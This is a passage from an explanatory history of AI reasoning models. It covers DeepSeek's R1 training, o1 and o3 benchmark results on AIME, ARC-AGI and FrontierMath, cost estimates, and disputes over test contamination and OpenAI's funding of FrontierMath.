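The ratio ρ_i is the updated model's probability of writing attempt o_i to question q, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. It starts at 1. In the example above, making a correct attempt 10% more likely raises its term by 0.17, while making a wrong attempt 10% less likely raises its term by 0.06. The "clip" function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a good attempt's term stops rising once its ratio passes 1 + ε in a given round. The last term is a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 rounds, so the model could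 change a great deal over the whole run.

This formula does not score individual steps. If a correct attempt contains a wrong turn that the model later notices and fixes, the update makes the whole text more likely, including the correction. If attempts with such corrections reach the right answer more often than others, the model will make more corrections, even though the formula does not reward checking directly.

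Little of the success came from GRPO itself. DeepSeek found that an older algorithm, carefully tuned, did nearly as well on a smaller model. In February 2024, seven months before o1, GRPO had raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, a modest gain. DeepSeek attributes the much larger gains of R1-Zero to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation for the reinforcement learning.

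### R1-Zero's learning curve

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 15-problem 2024 AIME throughout its training. The average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 attempts brought the final score to 86.7%.

The attempts also got longer as training went on, though DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek had capped attempts at 32,768 tokens, and it doubled the cap after round 8,200. Both the score and the length then jumped, which DeepSeek attributes to the higher cap. A forecaster who extended the curve from the first 8,000 rounds would not have predicted this.

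On MATH, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easier levels and stayed there. On the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%. Snell and colleagues had found that extra thinking helped very little on the questions their model most often got wrong. The two results are not directly comparable, because Snell's team measured difficulty by their own model's success rate, while MATH's levels reflect difficulty for humans. Still, training a model to think seems to help on harder problems than extra thinking time does without that training.

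DeepSeek also counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" in the model's chains of thought and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after round 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model developed the habit of reconsidering on its own. V3-Base's pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may complicate that interpretation. The text was collected only up to July 2024, though, so it cannot have included answers from o1.

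R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed Chinese and English within one answer and followed instructions much worse than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 examples. The first stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek warns that R1's conversational, first-person style of thinking comes largely from the examples it was trained on and does not show human-like intelligence.

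### What this says about o1

The little that OpenAI disclosed about o1's training fits this outline. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, its researchers gave an account similar to that of DeepSeek's researchers. Lightman, who had worked for years on getting models to solve math problems, recalled a training run that beat all their earlier systems. When he read the model's chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and take a step back, which he had doubted he would ever see a language model do.

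Outsiders can only infer how OpenAI rewarded o1 during training. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs a competition on ARC-AGI, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the rewards came from automatic checks for mathematics and code, and from people for less formal skills like planning. It also speculated that o1 searches through alternative lines of reasoning while it answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. Its reasoning training on such problems used only checks on final answers, and it does not search when answering. A model can therefore reach o1's level in mathematics without human rewards or search, though OpenAI may have used them anyway.

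### o1's scores

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and with o1-preview, an early version that it released on the day of the announcement. It tested o1 at its highest setting for inference compute, and all the scores are its own:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
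| Codeforces rating (percentile) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The main text of OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o a score of 12% on the AIME, or 1.8 problems out of 15, but the figures in the table come to 1.4 problems on a single attempt and 2.0 by majority vote. OpenAI does not explain the 12%, which may come from a different number of attempts. The difference is less than half a problem, so it hardly affects the claim that o1 was far better, but it does affect estimates of how much extra pretraining would have matched o1's gain. With the invented slope from the last section, starting from the single-attempt score of 9.3% instead of 12% raises the estimate from about 9,000 times the compute to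 about 22,000 times.

Measured the same way, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the AIME and o1 scored 74.4%. On MATH, o1 made about an eighth as many errors as GPT-4o. OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website, under rules that closely matched the site's. o1's rating was 865 points higher than GPT-4o's, and in a standard Elo system a gap that size means the stronger player should win over 99% of the time.

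### Accuracy and compute

OpenAI's two charts plot o1's single-attempt AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering. The compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples of compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts.

ARC Prize described the inference chart as log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. If each doubling added 5 percentage points, a model that scored 40% with one unit of compute would score 45% with two units, 50% with four and 80% with 256. Each 5-point gain would take twice as much extra compute as the one before. The line also has to flatten as accuracy nears 100%.

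OpenAI put no amounts of compute on either axis. Readers could see that more compute helped, but not whether going from 40% to 80% took 10 or 10,000 times as much. This makes the charts much less useful for forecasting than the scaling law for pretraining.

Accuracy had also grown log-linearly with inference compute before o1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had scored 43% on ARC-AGI's public tasks by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and testing each one on the task's example grids. ARC Prize reports that his accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of programs. Trial and error produces this pattern whenever there is a way to recognise a correct answer. ARC Prize estimated that a model would need over 100 million programs per task to beat the benchmark this way.

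### Majority voting and its limits

Majority voting is the simplest way to use more inference compute. It works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, while on another problem the proportions are reversed. The chance that the vote comes out right is:

| Number of attempts | Model is right 60% of the time | Model is right 40% of the time |
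|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 65 | about 95% | about 5% |

Voting makes success nearly certain on the first problem and failure nearly certain on the second, so the average over the two remains 50%. The overall score improves only if problems of the first kind outnumber those of the second, or if the wrong answers are scattered. If every mistake on the second problem led to a different number, the right answer would win easily with about 26 of 65 votes. AIME answers can be any of 1,000 numbers, so mistakes have plenty of room to scatter.

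Voting raised o1's AIME score from 74.4% to 83.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 9.3% to 13.4%, since GPT-4o's most common answer was rarely the right one. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o but only 0.7 for o1, probably because o1's long chains of thought already remove many of the random errors that voting corrects.

More votes don't change the result once the most common answer is clear. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% on a single attempt and 26 problems (86.7%) by majority vote over 64 attempts. At least one of those attempts was right on 27 problems (90%), so even a perfect way of picking among them would have solved only one more.

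OpenAI had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and used a trained scoring function to pick one, which raised the score to 93%. It also tried this approach at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using a version of o1 with extra training in programming. The model could submit 50 programs per problem and scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Choosing submissions at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, so it could already write many of the winning programs but could not reliably identify them.

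### s1: an open test of longer thinking

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get an improvement from longer thinking in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions with chains of thought by a Google reasoning model, removed those that either of two smaller models could already solve, and chose 1,000 of the rest, spread over 50 subjects. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

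The 2025 paper "s1: Simple test-time scaling" describes a way to directly control how long a model reasons. The method shortens the chain of thought by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthens it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found all three.

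On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the original model solved 8 (26.7%). After training on the 1,000 examples it solved 15 (50.0%), and with forced longer thinking it solved 17 (56.7%), so most of the gain came from the training. Forced thinking added 0.4 points on a set of 500 MATH problems and 3 points on GPQA Diamond. Its AIME gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took a majority vote, but it still scored below the trained model.

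s1 is good evidence that some of what reasoning training produces is easy to copy. It is weaker evidence about how the skill arises, because the 1,000 examples came from a model that already had it. DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a Qwen model of the same size. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47.0% on the AIME, while training on R1's chains of thought brought it to 72.6%.

### Where o1 gained little

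OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. The raters strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks, such as editing text. The science questions show a similar pattern, with o1 scoring 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. On MMLU, which largely tests knowledge, o1 gained less than 3 points and scored below o1-preview, though GPT-4o had already scored 88%.

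In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Brown said that longer thinking helps when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. A Sudoku is an example, because anyone with enough time can try possibilities until one fits. Longer thinking won't help you name the capital of Bhutan if you don't know it.

R1's results fit this fairly well. Compared with V3, R1 gained about 41 points on the AIME but only 5 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, R1 gained 7 points and R1-Zero barely 1, even though software fixes can be checked automatically. DeepSeek says the tests take so long to run that it could not do much reinforcement learning on these tasks.

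ARC-AGI does not fit so neatly. A program can check the answers, and people find them easy to recognise, yet o1-preview did only moderately well. ARC Prize tested it the day after the announcement, using the same prompt for every model:

| Model | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 minutes |
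| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 minutes |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 1.1 minutes |

o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, did about as well on the public tasks in a fourteenth of the time. ARC Prize's explanation was that o1 had learned to reuse kinds of reasoning it had met in training, and would still struggle with tasks that require a new kind. That was a reasonable reading of these scores, but it faced a severe test when OpenAI announced o3's results on the same benchmark three months later.

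### A new kind of scaling or a better prompt?

A sceptic could argue that o1 mostly reused an old technique. Chains of thought had improved scores for years, and perhaps o1 simply wrote longer ones without being asked. On this view, the pretrained model already had the ability, and a better prompt could have brought it out.

R1-Zero gives the clearest test of the training's effect, because its prompt stayed the same throughout. The prompt already asked the model to reason before answering, and the pretrained model scored 15.6% on the AIME with it. The rise to 77.9% came from training and the longer answers it led to.

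DeepSeek also checked whether GPT-4o could catch up by using as many tokens as a reasoning model. On 366 problems from 2024 contests, R1 solved 61.8% and averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o attempts use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1, but voting among them barely improved its score. DeepSeek attributes this to the fact that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a long chain of thought can return to an earlier step and fix it.

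Memorised exam questions could also make a trained model look better than it is. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions, but says its filter could not catch paraphrases. It therefore tested its models on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems, slightly fewer than on the 2024 exam, while V3, which has the same pretraining, fell from 5.9 to 3.3. The advantage from reasoning training therefore grew from six problems to eight.

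The pretrained model matters a great deal. GRPO can't learn from problems the model never solves, and DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning. But drawing out that potential took training on millions of attempts whose answers were checked, and no prompt that DeepSeek or Muennighoff's team tried came close to matching the results.

It is harder to say whether this amounted to a new scaling law. A forecaster in September 2024 had good reason to add reasoning training as a second input alongside pretraining, since o1 improved smoothly as OpenAI increased it. But the evidence was one company's chart for one exam, without the amounts of compute needed to fit a curve. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1-Zero's curve with full details of the run, but it covered only one run, and the score jumped when DeepSeek changed a setting.

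## December 2024: o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize had concluded from o1-preview's 18% on ARC-AGI-1 that reasoning models would still struggle with puzzles of a new kind. On 20 December 2024, three months later, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that a model called o3 had solved 75.7% of the same hidden tasks, and 87.5% with far more inference compute. (OpenAI skipped the name o2 over trademark concerns.)

### Five years of slow progress

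Larger language models had brought less improvement on ARC-AGI than on any other well-known test. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) traces the scores back to the first contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The table below gives the main scores. Contest entries run offline on the private tasks. The semi-private tasks are also unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to commercial models over the internet, so they could leak.

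| System | Year | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, asked directly | 2020 | 0% | public |
| Winner of the first contest, program search | 2020 | 20% | private |
| All entries to the first contest, pooled | 2020 | 49% | private |
| Best contest entry | 2023 | 33% | private |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 2024 | 5% (9% on public tasks) | semi-private |
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o with program search | 2024 | 43% | semi-private |
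| Berman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with program search | 2024 | 53.6% | semi-private |
| MindsAI, training on each puzzle | 2024 | 55.5% | private |

On the public tasks, language models went from 0% to 9% in four years. The usual summary, 0% to 5%, compares two different sets of tasks. Both final scores were far below what simple programs had reached in 2020. The winner of the first contest used brute force, trying combinations of ready-made grid operations until one turned every example input into its output. The 49% is the share of tasks that at least one team solved, mostly with variations on this method, so no single system had that score. The best single program of this kind ever made reached 40%.

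Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) say in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI scores stayed near 34%. The multiple looks too high if it means training compute, because 10,000 times GPT-3's compute would be over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any public estimate for a model of that period. The increase was still certainly large, but it raised scores very little. Scores were also so close to zero that forecasters could not tell how steep the curve was or where it would start to rise.

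### What Chollet had argued

In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize contest. That month, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet what it would mean if the largest language model of the following year scored 80% on ARC-AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that this would happen, and Knoop expected the benchmark to take years to beat.

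Chollet argued that a language model stores a huge number of small programs, or patterns for solving problems, and looks up the one that fits the prompt. In his view, more pretraining adds patterns, which makes the model more skilful but not more intelligent. He defines intelligence as the ability to put together a new program for a task you haven't been prepared for, which each ARC puzzle requires. He rejected the idea that models fail because they cannot read grids, saying that after a little further training on some of the tasks, a model easily handles small variations of them.

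He pointed to the contest's best language-model entries as evidence. They used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Chollet said the same systems scored 1% or 2% without this step.

Patel told Chollet that many researchers agreed pretraining was not enough, but thought the missing part would be fairly easy to add within a couple of years. One proposal was to use reinforcement learning to encourage the chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, which fits that description fairly well. Chollet replied that the missing part was "the very hard and unobvious part", and that events would settle the question. He expected the solution to be a search through possible programs, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

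Greenblatt's experiment that same month, which raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, gave each side some support. The model wrote thousands of programs per puzzle and repaired the most promising failures, which was close to the method Chollet had recommended, and the programs were checked outside the model. But a frozen language model had written every program, including correct ones for puzzles it could not solve when asked directly. So the model already had some of the ability but lacked a way to find and recognise its own good answers.

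Chollet and his colleagues estimated that reaching 85% with Greenblatt's method would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Jeremy Berman did better by running an evolutionary search with a stronger model, as he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. The contest report, published in early December, concluded that ARC-AGI remained unbeaten "by a considerable margin".

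### The test of o3

ARC Prize tested o3 on both the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction it used two settings, in which the model attempted every task either 6 times or 1,024 times. The prompt was short. According to a post by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, collected in *o3 oh my*, it asked the model to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, has the results:

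| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

The last column is total tokens divided by the number of tasks and the number of samples per task. On the semi-private tasks, o3 wrote about 42,000 words per attempt in both settings, so all the extra compute went into more attempts. ARC Prize reports a 172-fold difference in compute between the settings, but the token totals for the public tasks differ only about 86-fold. ARC Prize does not explain this discrepancy in its post.

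On the semi-private tasks, 172 times the compute added 11.8 percentage points. Since 172 is 10 to the power of 2.24, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was

$$\frac{87.5 - 75.7}{\log_{10} 172} = \frac{11.8}{2.24} \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

On the public tasks, the score rose 3.9 points per tenfold increase in compute if the ratio was 172, and 4.5 points if it was 86. These slopes are rough because each score, with 100 tasks, has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. But o1's majority vote on the AIME had nearly the same slope, since 64 times the compute added 8.9 points, or 4.9 per tenfold increase.

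At 5.3 points per tenfold increase, going from 87.5% to 95% would take about 26 times as much compute, and probably more because the curve flattens near the top. Extrapolating the same rate down to a single attempt gives a score of about 72%. The true score may well have been lower, since voting tends to help most over the first few attempts. Even so, the number of attempts clearly explains little of the jump from GPT-4o's 5%, most of which came from what o3 could do within one chain of thought.

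### What it cost

The cost figures quoted for this test differ by a factor of ten, although the token counts never changed. OpenAI had no price for o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize multiplied the token counts by another model's price, and later changed which model's price it used twice.

| Price used | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| o1, about $60 per million tokens (December 2024) | $20 | $3,460 |
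| o1-pro, about $600 per million (March 2025) | $200 | $20,000 to $34,000 |
| o3-pro, $80 per million (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

The first row comes from *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the second row, Chollet and his colleagues give $20,000 in their paper on ARC-AGI-2, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* gives a figure closer to $30,000. At o1-pro's price, the tokens would cost about $34,000. ARC Prize seems to have missed one entry in its last revision. Its table still lists $66,772 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks, ten times the $6,677 that Willison copied in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* on the day of the announcement. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900.

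Whether the 75.7% counted as a record also depends on the price used. ARC Prize's public leaderboard let entrants spend up to $10,000 on all 500 tasks. The 6-sample runs together cost about $8,700 at o1's price, $87,000 at o1-pro's and $11,600 at o3-pro's. These are estimates, as OpenAI has not published what it spent. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so o3 cost more than a person on every estimate.

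o3 could not have won the $600,000 grand prize either. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* sets out the conditions: at least 85% on the private tasks, from open-source code that finishes within 12 hours on the contest's servers with no internet access.

### A search through chains of thought?

Chollet called the result a step change in ability and wrote that all intuitions about AI would have to adjust. He added that o3 was not general intelligence, since it failed some very easy puzzles. He argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores, so o3 proved that "architecture is everything". He speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model judges which are promising, much as AlphaZero searches through moves in a game. He took the tens of millions of tokens per task as a sign of this search.

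Whether Chollet's June forecast failed depends on this guess. Within six months of the forecast, a system built on a language model had passed 80% on ARC-AGI. If o3 was a language model steered by a separate search, Chollet was right that language models needed a new component, and wrong mainly about how long it would take to build. If o3 was an ordinary language model with more reinforcement learning, the researchers Patel described were right that the missing part was easy to add.

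OpenAI's researchers described the second kind of system. On the day o3 was announced, Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training further. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), from a newsletter on AI research, supports this with arithmetic. Nearly 60 million tokens divided among 1,024 separate attempts comes to about 55,000 each, a plausible length for one chain of thought, so the total doesn't imply a search, even though no known model could write a single answer of 60 million tokens. It concludes that o3 most likely took the most common answer from many attempts, and that nothing points to a new architecture. An earlier post, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, had made the same case about o1, arguing that all the searching happened during training.

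The arithmetic fits the semi-private results very well, because the tokens per attempt are the same in both settings. But ARC Prize lists an average time of 1.3 minutes per task for the 6-sample setting, which implies that the model wrote 56,000 tokens at over 700 a second, much faster than large models normally ran. Perhaps each "sample" consisted of several chains written in parallel, or ARC Prize averaged the time over tasks that ran in parallel.

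The simpler account is more likely. DeepSeek's R1 showed a month later that reinforcement learning could match o1 in mathematics without the model searching as it answers. This weakens Chollet's claim that "architecture is everything", but not his claim that a larger GPT-4 would have fallen far short. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* argues that o3's score reflects knowledge and computing power spent on search, and no intelligence. R1's result weakens this argument too, because the paper assumes that Chollet's description of the search is correct.

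The jump was very fast, but o3 extended a climb that was already under way. Knoop's list of scores, which Interconnects reprinted, has o1-preview at 21% (its score on the public tasks), o1 on its high setting at 32% and o1 pro at about 50%. All three models came out between September and December 2024.

### Other explanations for the score

The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested had trained on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize disclosed this in its post but had no version without that training to compare it with. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote that this raised serious questions about the announcement. Rythm Garg of OpenAI answered that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that the company did no further training on ARC, and that the team did not have the benchmark in mind.

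Training on those puzzles was allowed. Chollet published them for that purpose, and the evaluation tasks each follow a different rule. Other leading entries had trained on far more puzzles, and one public collection that contestants used contains 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles. So 300 puzzles probably can't account for a rise of 50 points or more. They may have taught o3 the format and the usual kinds of rule, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many points that added.

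Mike Bober-Irizar proposed a different explanation, also collected in *o3 oh my*. He found that language models do much worse on puzzles with larger grids, while people do not. When he tested o1-mini on an enlarged version of ARC, it solved 80% fewer tasks even though the solutions were the same. Most ARC tasks contain between 512 and 2,048 squares, and he thought o3 was the first model that could handle text grids of that size reliably. If so, some of the jump came from o3's ability to read the puzzles, and earlier models were better at reasoning than their scores suggested. This contradicts Chollet's claim to Patel that models read the grids without difficulty. Bober-Irizar's experiment is stronger evidence than Chollet's because it changes the grid size and keeps the rule the same.

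The benchmark was also weaker than it had looked. Chollet noted in the same post that a large ensemble of contest entries, each using about $10 of computing, could now score 81% on the private tasks. That was higher than o3's 75.7% and far cheaper, though on a different set of 100 puzzles. The o3 score was still better evidence of where AI stood, because o3 was a general model that also improved on programming and mathematics (the next section covers its FrontierMath result), while the contest entries were built only to solve ARC. But a test that an ensemble of small, specialised programs can nearly solve cannot show much about general intelligence by itself.

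### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one tested in December, now called o3-preview. The released model could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles, and users could not get as much inference compute as the preview had used. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reported that the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

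At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first. If unanswered tasks count as wrong, the score is about 30%.

The released model therefore scored at least 20 points below the preview at the settings that could be scored. The difference can't be attributed to the missing ARC training, because OpenAI had also changed the model and its compute. The December score showed what OpenAI could achieve with a lot of compute, while the April score showed what a customer could buy four months later.

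### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder version of the benchmark in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle usually combines several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape. Chollet and his colleagues chose tasks that brute-force program search was unlikely to solve.

ARC Prize also tested people more rigorously than before. In its sessions, 407 volunteers solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all the candidate puzzles. ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved, and the success rate on those was 66%. Programming experience and skill in mathematics made no clear difference.

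In December Chollet had predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without practice. Some readers took 30% as a measured result. The scores of May 2025 were much lower:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% |
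| o4-mini, medium setting | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low setting | 23.3% | 0.9% |

Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise, so the table does not show that o3 was better than the brute-force program of 2020. Chollet's forecast of a score under 30% held, but this was a weak test of it. Almost any poor result would be under 30%, and the table lists the released o3 at medium compute, whereas he was writing about the preview at high compute.

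The low scores later improved. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest reached 24% on the private tasks, at about $0.20 per task. They identify the year's main idea as the refinement loop, in which a system writes a solution for one puzzle, then repeatedly checks and improves it. By March 2026 the best scores were 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of more than 66 approaches. Much as Chollet did in 2024, the survey interprets the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that every current method accumulates abilities without discovering abstractions the way people do.

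Six months later most of that drop had disappeared. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of about 95% on ARC-AGI-2. The figure is OpenAI's own, and a high score doesn't show how a model solves the puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from noise level to near saturation in about 16 months, while scores on the original ARC-AGI had taken five years to rise from GPT-3's 0% to o3's 87.5%.

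## November 2024 to July 2025: FrontierMath and the Mathematical Olympiad

On the day OpenAI reported o3's ARC-AGI scores, it also announced that the model had solved just over a quarter of FrontierMath. Epoch AI had released the benchmark six weeks earlier, when no model it tested could solve 2% of the problems. They were new and closer to research than to school contests, so a high score was hard to attribute to memorization, but o3's result was also the most disputed of the period.

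### How Epoch built the benchmark

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, including professors, writers of Olympiad questions and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, Epoch paid up to $1,000 per problem and collected the problems over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Using Signal kept them off the open web, where companies collect training text.

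The answer to each FrontierMath problem is a whole number or an object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression, and a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days.

The models can write and run Python code, look at the output and change their approach before submitting an answer. Under the current rules, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model submits its answer as a short Python function and has a limit of one million tokens per problem. At 660,000 tokens it must submit an answer, even if it hasn't finished working. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero.

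In November 2024, Epoch ran FrontierMath on six leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview. All of them scored under 2%. Reasoning training had raised o1-preview's AIME score to nearly five times GPT-4o's, but the model still scored near zero on FrontierMath. As with ARC-AGI, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate from scores near zero.

### What mathematicians expected

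Epoch showed some of the harder problems to Fields medallists. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them would be to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and that they were at a different level of difficulty from Olympiad problems.

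Epoch AI also interviewed both men about the longer term, along with Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, and Evan Chen, an Olympiad expert. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years. Tao did not expect AI to do research on its own within three or four years, though he thought full automation might be possible within a decade with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

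Tao's most specific concern was that models did not learn from a failed attempt how to adjust their strategy. He attributed this partly to the training text, because mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out their failed attempts. Epoch noted that reinforcement learning on chains of thought, as in o1, might fill this gap, but that nobody yet knew whether it would be enough. Two months later, DeepSeek published a training method that did include failures, with R1-Zero learning from millions of its own right and wrong attempts.

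None of these remarks is a forecast of a benchmark score. Tao gave no date or probability, and "near term" is vague. Still, his remark clearly implied that no model would soon solve many of these problems on its own, and on 20 December OpenAI claimed that one of its models had done so.

### OpenAI's 25% and its access to the problems

When OpenAI announced o3, Mark Chen, a research executive at the company, said the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. OpenAI ran the test itself.

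OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. However, Epoch AI concedes in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

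OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more for the score than its funding did. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch was still finalising that set in January, so it could not have used it to check the December score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised the ARC-AGI announcement, asked whether OpenAI had trained on them "directly or indirectly". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on withheld problems.

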